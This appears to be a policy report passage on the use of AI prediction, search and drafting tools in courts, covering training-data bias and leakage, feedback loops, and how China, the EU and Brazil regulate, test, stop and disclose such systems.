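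Date-ordered testing is harder with large language models, because their training data may include the judgment being tested, commentary on it, or later cases that rely on it. A model may then reproduce the result from that data instead of predicting it. The safe approach is to test on cases decided after the model's training data ends, and to repeat the test for every new model.

Developers can give recent judgments more weight, or record the law in force at the time of each one. These methods work for gradual change, but no judgments exist under a new law on the day it takes effect, so a model trained on outcomes has nothing to learn from. A language model can read the new statute, as a judge can, if someone gives it the text.

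### Unequal treatment in past outcomes

If courts have treated some groups worse than others, a model that reproduces their decisions will do so too. The United States Sentencing Commission reported in 2023 that Black men received federal sentences 13.4% longer than white men's, after accounting for differences such as the offence and criminal history. Some of the gap may come from factors the Commission couldn't measure, but a model trained on those sentences would learn the whole gap.

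Until 2022, Chinese rules generally set lower compensation for death or disabling injury if the victim counted as rural rather than urban. The Supreme People's Court ended this difference for injuries caused on or after 1 May 2022, and courts now apply the urban income figure to everyone. A model trained on older judgments would keep recommending less for a rural victim than for an urban one with the same injury.

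Deleting the word "rural" from the training texts wouldn't solve the problem if the texts still gave each victim's occupation and county. Farm workers from poorer counties received lower awards, so the model could learn to predict lower awards from those details. An address, a school or a way of speaking can also reveal a person's group.

A common test changes one detail and compares the results. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models short statements by defendants, written in either African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race. The models convicted speakers of African American English in 69% of cases and speakers of standard American English in 62%. For murder, they chose the death penalty in 28% and 23% of cases, respectively. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, and no court used them this way, but the test is easy to repeat on newer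 models. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) examines how language models divide parenting time in a Czech family case, and whether changing the facts brings out a bias for or against mothers or fathers.

Paired tests can miss unequal treatment that happened before a case reached court. If police search young men from one district more often, those men will have longer criminal records, and a model that gives equal sentences for equal records will pass the test while reproducing the effects of the unequal policing. Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues (2022) instead compared models' accuracy across groups, using decisions from Switzerland, China, the US Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights. Accuracy often differed between groups such as regions, languages or genders, and none of the training methods designed to reduce these differences did so reliably. Even equal accuracy would not show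 that a model is fair, because it could predict unfair outcomes equally well for everyone. A court needs to run both kinds of test, and then decide as a legal matter which differences it can justify.

### Written rules as an alternative

Shanghai's courts plan to calculate answers to some questions that other developers would give to a prediction model. The case-handling tender includes sentencing tools for three offences: obstructing public officials, dangerous driving and assaulting police officers. Software reads the case file and lists the relevant factors. For dangerous driving these include the blood-alcohol level, responsibility for an accident, fleeing the scene, driving on a motorway, carrying paying passengers and having false number plates. For the other two offences, the tool then calculates a base sentence, the adjustments and a final range.

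The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Under China's sentencing rules, a judge first applies adjustments such as the one for youth, then adds up the others and applies the total. Suppose the base sentence for obstructing an official is 10 months. The offender is 17, so the judge takes off 30%, leaving 7 months. Surrendering to the police takes off 20% and slightly injuring the official adds 10%, so the judge takes off a further 10%, leaving 6.3 months. A defence lawyer who thinks youth should count for 40% can point to the youth adjustment and show that the change would reduce the sentence to 5.4 months.

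A traffic-accident calculator in the same tender works the same way. It multiplies the official annual income figure by a disability score and a number of years. The score runs from 0.1 for the lightest of ten grades to 1.0 for the most serious. The number of years is 20, minus one for each year of age above 60, with a minimum of five. If the income figure is 90,000 yuan, a 50-year-old with the lightest disability gets 90,000 × 20 × 0.1 = 180,000 yuan, and a 70-year-old with the same disability gets 90,000 yuan. When the income figure rises to 95,000 yuan, a staff member changes one setting and the next result is correct, whereas a prediction model would need several thousand new judgments to learn the change.

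Rules also have faults. Someone chose the 30% for youth, possibly after looking at past sentences, so a formula can carry over old sentencing practice too. A rule also does not account for circumstances its authors left out. The Shanghai tools depend on software to find the factors, and it can miss a surrender or treat a disputed fact as settled. The judge therefore has to check the list of factors before looking at the number.

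Parts of the design are worrying. The tender requires the dangerous-driving tool to produce a range that fits the prosecutors' recommendation, which ties the court's calculation to the position of one party. The tools for obstruction and assaulting police must warn of the risk of a public reaction, although public anger is a poor reason for a longer sentence. They must also analyse whether the defendant could be innocent, but the entry for dangerous driving doesn't mention such an analysis.

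Prediction models can still show what courts usually do, which helps litigants decide whether to settle, and reveal where practice has drifted from the rule. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* suggests using them to point out common errors in lawyers' briefs, since a lawyer can ignore the suggestion, but opposes letting them make decisions or final recommendations. Medvedeva and colleagues likewise reject using their own models to decide cases. Courts should apply a statute or formula where one settles the question. Where judges have discretion, such as in compensation for pain, a prediction can describe past practice, and the court should present it as such.

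### Two French projects

France tried to bring outcome prediction to its courts twice and dropped it both times. In spring 2017 the appeal courts of Rennes and Douai tested software from the company Predictice, which estimated a claim's chances of success and the likely compensation from earlier appeal decisions. That October the justice ministry and the Rennes court announced that the version tested added nothing to judges' deliberation and decision-making, and that judges already had good tools for analysing case law.

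The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice described the trial in its 2018 ethical charter on AI. It reported that the software had produced some absurd results because it confused words that merely appeared in a judgment with the reasons that had decided the case. The trial was short and the software primitive by today's standards, and a current language model would make that mistake less often. But judges who can already look up past awards would still gain little from a forecast of their own decision.

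A decree of 27 March 2020 allowed the French justice ministry to spend two years on DataJust, a project to develop an algorithm using personal-injury appeal decisions from 2017 to 2019. The ministry wanted to draw up an indicative compensation scale for victims, insurers and judges to use. Lawyers' groups and others challenged the decree, partly over privacy, but France's highest administrative court rejected the challenges on 30 December 2021. The ministry abandoned the project within weeks, reportedly because a reliable result would have taken far more work than it could justify. That reason is plausible, because personal-injury awards depend on medical details that judgments record unevenly.

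In September 2017, France also adopted a written scale for compensation after unfair dismissal. It sets minimum and maximum compensation in months' pay, based on length of service. Unions attacked the maximum as too low, and some lower courts refused to apply it until the Cour de cassation upheld it in 2022. Critics could challenge the numbers directly because everyone could read them. If DataJust had produced a similar scale from past decisions, critics would have had to argue about how the judgments were selected and how the model was set up.

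### A model that learns from its own influence

Once judges use a model's predictions, their decisions become training data for its next version. Suppose courts have awarded an average of 10,000 yuan for a certain injury, and a new law raises the proper award to 12,500. The judges know this, and their own estimates now average 12,500. But the software shows them the old average, and each judge settles halfway between that figure and her own estimate. Developers then retrain the model on the latest awards.

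| Round | Average shown by the model | Average award | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 11,250 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 11,250 | 11,875 | 625 |
| 3 | 11,875 | 12,188 | 312 |

The awards approach the right level, but claimants in each round still receive too little. If 1,000 people receive awards in the first round, together they lose 1.25 million yuan. If the developers retrain on all the awards, including those made under the old law, and each round has as many cases as the original data, the awards rise more slowly, to 11,250, 11,563 and 11,719 yuan in the first three rounds.

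The outcome depends heavily on how much judges defer to the software. If they give the model's figure a weight of 90%, the average awards are 10,250, 10,475 and 10,678. If they always follow it, awards stay at 10,000 and the model's predictions become perfectly accurate.

The tool appears to do better when measured by the spread of awards. If the judges' own views have a standard deviation of 2,000 yuan and each judge moves halfway towards the same figure, the standard deviation of the awards is 1,000 yuan. A court that measures consistency would report in the first round, when the average award is furthest below the proper one, that the tool had halved the differences between judges.

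That consistency has some value. The typical error of an award (the square root of the average squared error) would be 2,000 yuan without the software and about 1,600 in the first round with it, though awards would then be too low on average. If the judges had already agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 1,000 yuan, the software would raise the typical error from 1,000 to about 1,350. A tool that makes judges more consistent helps most where they disagree widely and the law is stable.

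A court can break the loop by withholding the model's figure from judges in some cases, say one in ten chosen at random. Awards in those cases will average about 12,500 yuan from the start, and a model retrained on them alone will show the right figure from the second round. With a standard deviation of 2,000 yuan, some 400 such cases would be enough to estimate the average to within about 200 yuan. The parties in these cases would get less consistent awards, and judges may remember the model's figure from their other cases. The method is still much better than retraining on all cases, and it lets the court measure the software's effect on awards.

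### AI-drafted judgments in the collection

Models can be trained on the wording of judgments as well as their outcomes. Hou and colleagues describe judgments as the most important type of text that developers use to adapt general language models to law. In Shenzhen, a model drafts the reasons for a judgment and judges revise them, so a later model trained on the city's judgments will learn partly from text that an earlier model wrote.

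Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of a model trains only on the previous one's output, rare content disappears first and quality eventually collapses. Courts are unlikely to reach that point, because judges edit the drafts and older human-written judgments remain in the collection. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that quality stayed stable when they kept the original data and added generated text to it. The more likely harm is the loss of unusual reasoning. If a drafting model words every rejected gambling defence in the same way, later models will have fewer examples of how a judge might have accepted one.

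AI drafting should also make leakage worse. The Shenzhen system writes reasons to support a decision the judge has already reached, and does so more uniformly than hundreds of judges with different habits would. The wording of judgments will become more closely tied to their results, making outcomes easier to predict from the text. Scores on prediction tests could then rise every year without any improvement in forecasts for pending cases.

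A record of how each judgment was produced would help show where a model may have influenced it. The record could include whether the judge saw a prediction, whether software drafted the reasons, and which version of the model was used. Courts that keep the first draft with the final text can also see what the judge changed. These changes may be the most useful training data in the file, because each one marks a point where a judge rejected the model's answer.

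## Approving, disclosing and stopping a court system

Whether a court must keep such a record, or test its software at all, depends mainly on the country. China relies on a policy document from its highest court. The European Union has a statute, but its rules for court systems don't apply yet. Brazil's courts already work under a binding resolution that sorts their uses of AI by risk.

### Assistance only in China

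The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) are still the main Chinese text on AI in courts. They encourage courts to build similar-case search, drafting tools and deviation alerts. AI may not decide cases in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. Its results serve only as a reference for trials or their supervision. Users may decline the tools or stop using them at any time. When a court introduces a system, it should explain the system's functions, performance and limits in plain terms and open it to review, evaluation and registration.

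In its 2026 work report, the Court repeated that AI only assists at trial and that only judges can bear responsibility. It also said the national case platform shifts supervision from reviewing cases after the event to issuing warnings while they are in progress. On 7 September 2026 the Court issued new opinions on AI, but Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that these guide courts in lawsuits over harm that AI causes.

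The 2022 Opinions set no tests or pass mark, and they don't require courts to tell the parties anything. They are also hard to reconcile with Shanghai's forced alerts, since a judge who has to answer a pop-up can hardly decline to use the tool. They address only courts, so they don't cover prosecutors' data models.

### The EU's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets heavy duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that a court, or someone acting on its behalf, uses to help research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. The supplier must manage risks, document the data, build in logs and human oversight, and state the system's accuracy. The court must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

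Four exceptions cover AI that does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, prepares for an assessment, or detects departures from earlier decisions and isn't meant to change a finished human assessment without proper review. None applies to a system that profiles people.

A program that finds a judgment by its number does only preparatory work for the judge. Shanghai's planned search, which scores how alike two cases are and highlights matching passages, is much closer to researching the law and would probably be high-risk. Shenzhen's drafting tool almost certainly would be, because it applies the law to the facts. A quality check on signed judgments may qualify for the exception on departures, but an alert that appears while the judge is still writing comes before the assessment is finished. Comparing named judges probably counts as profiling, which under EU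 data law includes evaluating someone's performance at work.

Software that only follows rules written by people is not AI under the Act, so the Act does not cover a program that counts the judges on a panel. Separate entries on law enforcement apply to prosecutors and cover tools that weigh evidence or profile people in criminal investigations. These entries could cover a model like Wenfeng's, which looked for people behind false employment claims, but would not cover Lujiang's search for missed court deadlines.

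These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already in service by then is covered only if its design changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installs a search program in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design therefore gets another two years and eight months to comply. Late standards are a good reason to delay the duties, but a weak one for exempting courts that buy a system just before the deadline.

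The same regulation weakened a useful check on suppliers that rely on an exception. They must still register the system and name the exception, but they no longer have to summarise why it applies. National authorities still enforce the rules for court systems. The Council of Europe, whose members include all the EU countries, says only that justice systems could count as high-risk, so courts should expect disputes about the exceptions.

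### Brazil's list and the international guidelines

Brazil's National Council of Justice supervises all the country's courts except the Supreme Federal Court. The council's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) treats finding relevant precedents and detecting departures from usual decisions as low-risk if the results support the court internally and don't replace human assessment. Drafting is also low-risk if the judge gives the instructions and finishes the text. Software is high-risk if it weighs evidence, calculates damages or reaches a conclusion about how the law or a precedent applies to specific facts.

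The difference between drafting and concluding is small. It would be low-risk for the judge in Ms Chen's loan suit to tell a model to write reasons for a decision in Chen's favour, but high-risk to ask it whether the gambling precedent applied. Where the court offers no model, judges may take out their own subscription to a commercial one, but they may not use it for high-risk purposes. A court can enforce this limit only if it records what judges ask the model.

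The resolution also bans software that ranks people by their behaviour or social situation to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are. If Ms Li had brought two hundred loan suits, a Brazilian court could not let a program rate her claim as less plausible for that reason. The CNJ's *Resolução Nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) changed only the membership of the national committee that oversees these rules.

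| Use | China, 2022 Opinions | EU AI Act | Brazil, Resolution 615 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-case search | Encouraged | Probably high-risk if it ranks by legal similarity | Low-risk |
| Drafting reasons | Encouraged | High-risk | Low-risk if the judge instructs and finishes |
| Deviation alert before signing | Encouraged, for reference | Probably high-risk | Low-risk |
| Suggested damages | Encouraged, for reference | High-risk if it uses AI | High-risk |
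| Prosecutors' search for suspects | Not covered | High-risk if it profiles people | Not covered |

The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) and UNESCO both published guidelines in December 2025. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) cover drafting tools like Shenzhen's, but not word searches or date checks. UNESCO's guidelines are broader and set out 15 principles for AI in courts and tribunals, including auditability and human oversight. Neither binds courts, but both can shape national rules. OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary* reports that 44% of the judicial staff surveyed already used AI tools and only 9% had received training.

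### An approval procedure

A court that wants a program to find similar cases and draft reasons in private loan suits, for example, should first write down who will see which results, at what point in a case, and which uses are forbidden. Brazil requires a plain statement of a high-risk system's aims, and courts there must register such a system before development starts. The French trial of 2017 is a warning, because the software added nothing to the tools judges already had. The court's statement should also bar court managers from using the search records to rate judges. Otherwise a tool approved to help judges could become a means of controlling them without anyone having decided that it should.

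The court then records the collection's sources and dates, the estimated share of missing cases by type of dispute, and the date of the last check for reversals. EU rules require developers to look for gaps in their data, and Brazil requires data that represent the variety of cases. Without such a record, a developer could easily overlook the crimes whose judgments had disappeared from the Chinese website by 2021. If the record shows few contested loan cases, the court can approve the system for search but not for drafting. The EU's 2026 changes also let developers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias if other data won't do and they delete the sensitive data afterwards.

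The next step is a test on cases later than those the developer used for training, with the files as they stood before the hearing. The European forecasting model whose score fell sharply on cases from 2020 would have failed such a test before any judge relied on it. EU law requires suppliers to choose their measures and thresholds before testing, and a court should do the same. Suppose a court will accept a program only if it misses an important case in fewer than 5% of searches. A program with a true miss rate of 5% would produce about ten misses in 200 searches. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the court can allow no more than four misses in those 200 searches.

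A program that passes should then run alongside normal work with its results hidden from the judges. Cho and colleagues' search system did much worse in the official test than in their own, so a supplier's figures can't replace a trial on the court's own cases. The one-month minimum that Shanghai set for its supervision software is too short for rare errors. If a court closes 500 loan suits a month and 1% of the judgments have a certain defect, about five judgments a month will have it. A check that misses half of these defects would still catch at least four of the five about 20% of the time. Over six months there would be about 30 defects, and the same check would catch at least 24 of them less than 0.1% of the time.

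The court needs a way to count missed errors. It also needs a rule for handling real errors that the silent program finds, because hiding a known error from the judge to protect the experiment would be indefensible. A colleague outside the case could review the alerts, tell the judge about any clear mistakes, such as an unlawfully formed panel, and keep a count of them.

Judges should use the program only after this, and at first only a randomly chosen group should use it. Pakistan's randomised trial shows that a court system can run such a trial. The Chinese Opinions, the AI Act and Brazil's resolution all rely on human review, but none requires a court to compare judges who use the program with judges who don't.

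How well judges review drafts can decide whether a drafting tool does more good than harm. Suppose judges writing alone make a serious mistake in 3% of judgments, and the program makes one in 5% of its drafts. If judges catch 60% of the mistakes in drafts, 2% of final judgments contain one and the tool helps. If they catch only 30%, the figure is 3.5% and the tool does harm. A court can measure the catch rate by asking judges to revise drafts of old cases in which staff have planted mistakes. It should repeat the test after a year, because people tend to check less carefully once a tool has usually been right.

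### Conditions for stopping

A court should decide in advance what will make it stop using a system, since its staff may depend on the system by the time something goes wrong. Brazil's resolution is the most specific of the texts here. Courts must report harmful incidents to the national committee within 72 hours, with the causes and the correction, and must suspend, correct or withdraw a system that proves discriminatory.

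| Event | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A draft puts a nonexistent case into a judgment | Stop drafting that day and check every judgment since the last update | The corrected Mississippi order still cited a nonexistent case |
| A statute or guiding case changes | Suspend the program for that type of dispute until it passes new tests | China withdrew four guiding cases in August 2026 |
| The supplier changes the model | Repeat the tests and the silent run | A fixed cut-off such as 70 points can let fewer cases through |
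| Two monthly samples in a row exceed the error limit | Suspend the program | The European model failed with no obvious change in the law |
| Nobody can remove a discriminatory bias | Withdraw the program for good | Brazil's resolution requires it |

The decision to stop a system should belong to an office that gains nothing from it. In Shanghai, where reports give the number of models each court has built, the department that built a model has a reason to keep it running. In Brazil, the bar association can read the impact assessments and ask the national committee to consider an audit if there are signs of a rights violation. This is a good arrangement because lawyers see mistakes that judges miss.

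Stopping the program doesn't correct the judgments it has already influenced. To find them, the court needs a log of which version each judge used, which cases it showed, and what the first draft contained. The AI Act requires users to keep logs for at least six months, and Brazil requires courts to keep a replaced dataset for at least a year. Both minimums are too short for retrials. An error like Che's wrongful conviction can take decades to discover, and by then nobody could examine any software's part in it without the log. The log for one case takes little storage, so the court should keep it as long as the case file. With the log, a court president in China could refer the affected judgments for retrial without waiting for each party to discover the error.

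### Who answers for a mistake

Chinese judges are responsible for the quality of their cases for life, Yicai reports. Li Bin, a Beijing lawyer quoted in Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026), wants judges to personally review the details of a case instead of relying on AI summaries, and calls for detailed guidelines. Sole responsibility gives a judge a strong reason to review the details herself, but it doesn't help with mistakes she can't see, such as a precedent that the search never returned. She also didn't choose the collection or the weights. If she alone is responsible for the result, the managers who approved the program and the company that built it have less reason to be careful.

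Brazil also holds the judge fully responsible for the decision and the information in it, but it requires a court that builds or buys a system to classify and monitor it and, if it is high-risk, to assess its impact. The AI Act divides the duties between supplier and user. Chinese courts could also divide responsibility without weakening the judge's position. The judge would be responsible for anything she could have checked in the file or on the screen, the court for approving a program without adequate tests, and the supplier for a change it didn't announce.

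If a court disciplines judges who ignore a correct alert but not those who follow a wrong one, judges will soon follow every alert. The formal rule that AI only assists would still be in force but would have little effect.

### What the parties may know and contest

Suppose Mr Zhou, the borrower in Chen's suit, loses and wants to appeal. He would want to know whether the judge used software, which cases it showed her, and whether an alert changed her draft.

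Rules on telling the parties that a court has used AI vary widely. Under the AI Act, people must be told when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, and anyone the decision seriously harms can ask what part the system played. Paraguay's Supreme Court requires disclosure when AI tools influence judicial processes, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*. Brazil lets judges choose whether to mention AI in a decision, but the court's internal system must record its use automatically. Chinese courts have no general duty to tell the parties, though in 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court required lawyers in a civil case to disclose their own use of AI fully, as Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government reports. Courts that need this information to assess lawyers' arguments should accept that lawyers may also need to know how a court used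 AI when they assess its reasoning.

The list of cases would be more useful to Zhou than just knowing that the judge used software. In a compulsory search, a Chinese judge already records the list, but in a report that the parties can't see. If Zhou could see that all ten results were wins for lenders, he could find the gambling precedent and put it before the appeal court. He would also need the program's version and weights, because a different weighting might have brought the precedent up. Suppliers may object that these are trade secrets. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consider a commercial risk score whose weights were secret, on condition that judges received a written warning about its limits. A defendant can't learn from such a warning whether the score is wrong in his own case.

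Alerts are the hardest part to disclose because judges' drafts and discussions are confidential in most systems. Suppose a judge plans to fine a fraud offender 20,000 yuan, receives an alert that similar offenders usually pay 50,000, and raises the fine. The offender sees only the final figure, so he can't point out that he repaid his victims while most people in the comparison group kept the money. In *Lobo Machado v. Portugal* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that parties must be able to know and comment on submissions meant to influence the court, even those of an independent state lawyer. A court could compare an alert to a clerk's private memo, which is fair if the alert flags a missing sentence or a wrong date but much less convincing if it brings in statistics from outside the file. The judge should show such statistics to both sides before relying on them.

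### The burden on courts

The main objection to disclosure is the work it requires. If staff spent two minutes on a disclosure note for each of the 36.2 million cases that Chinese courts closed in 2025, the notes would take about 1.2 million hours, a year's full-time work for some 670 people. Disclosure could also lead to appeals about the software instead of the dispute, and a losing party with money could demand the model's weights, the test results and an expert to interpret them. It could also reduce trust, if people value the same reasoning less once they learn that AI helped to write it.

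Courts can avoid most of the work of disclosure by having the software write the note. A system that logs its version and results for the court, as Brazil already requires, can add the same list to the part of the case file that the parties can read. Courts can also limit disclosure to tools that bear on the decision, which leaves out routine uses such as transcription.

To limit pointless appeals, courts should not overturn a judgment just because a search was not disclosed. The party would have to point to a specific error, such as a relevant case the program missed, a fact the summary left out or a comparison group that didn't fit. Zhou could do that with a one-page list, and an appeal court could treat the objection like any other argument about precedent. Access to the weights and test results could wait until a party has shown such an error.

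The concern about trust is a weaker reason for secrecy. Readers may be wrong to value a careful, well-checked judgment less because a model drafted it, but a court that hides the practice will lose more trust when a mistake exposes it, as happened with the Mississippi order. Courts with good test results could publish them alongside the notice, so that people can judge the system on evidence rather than suspicion.
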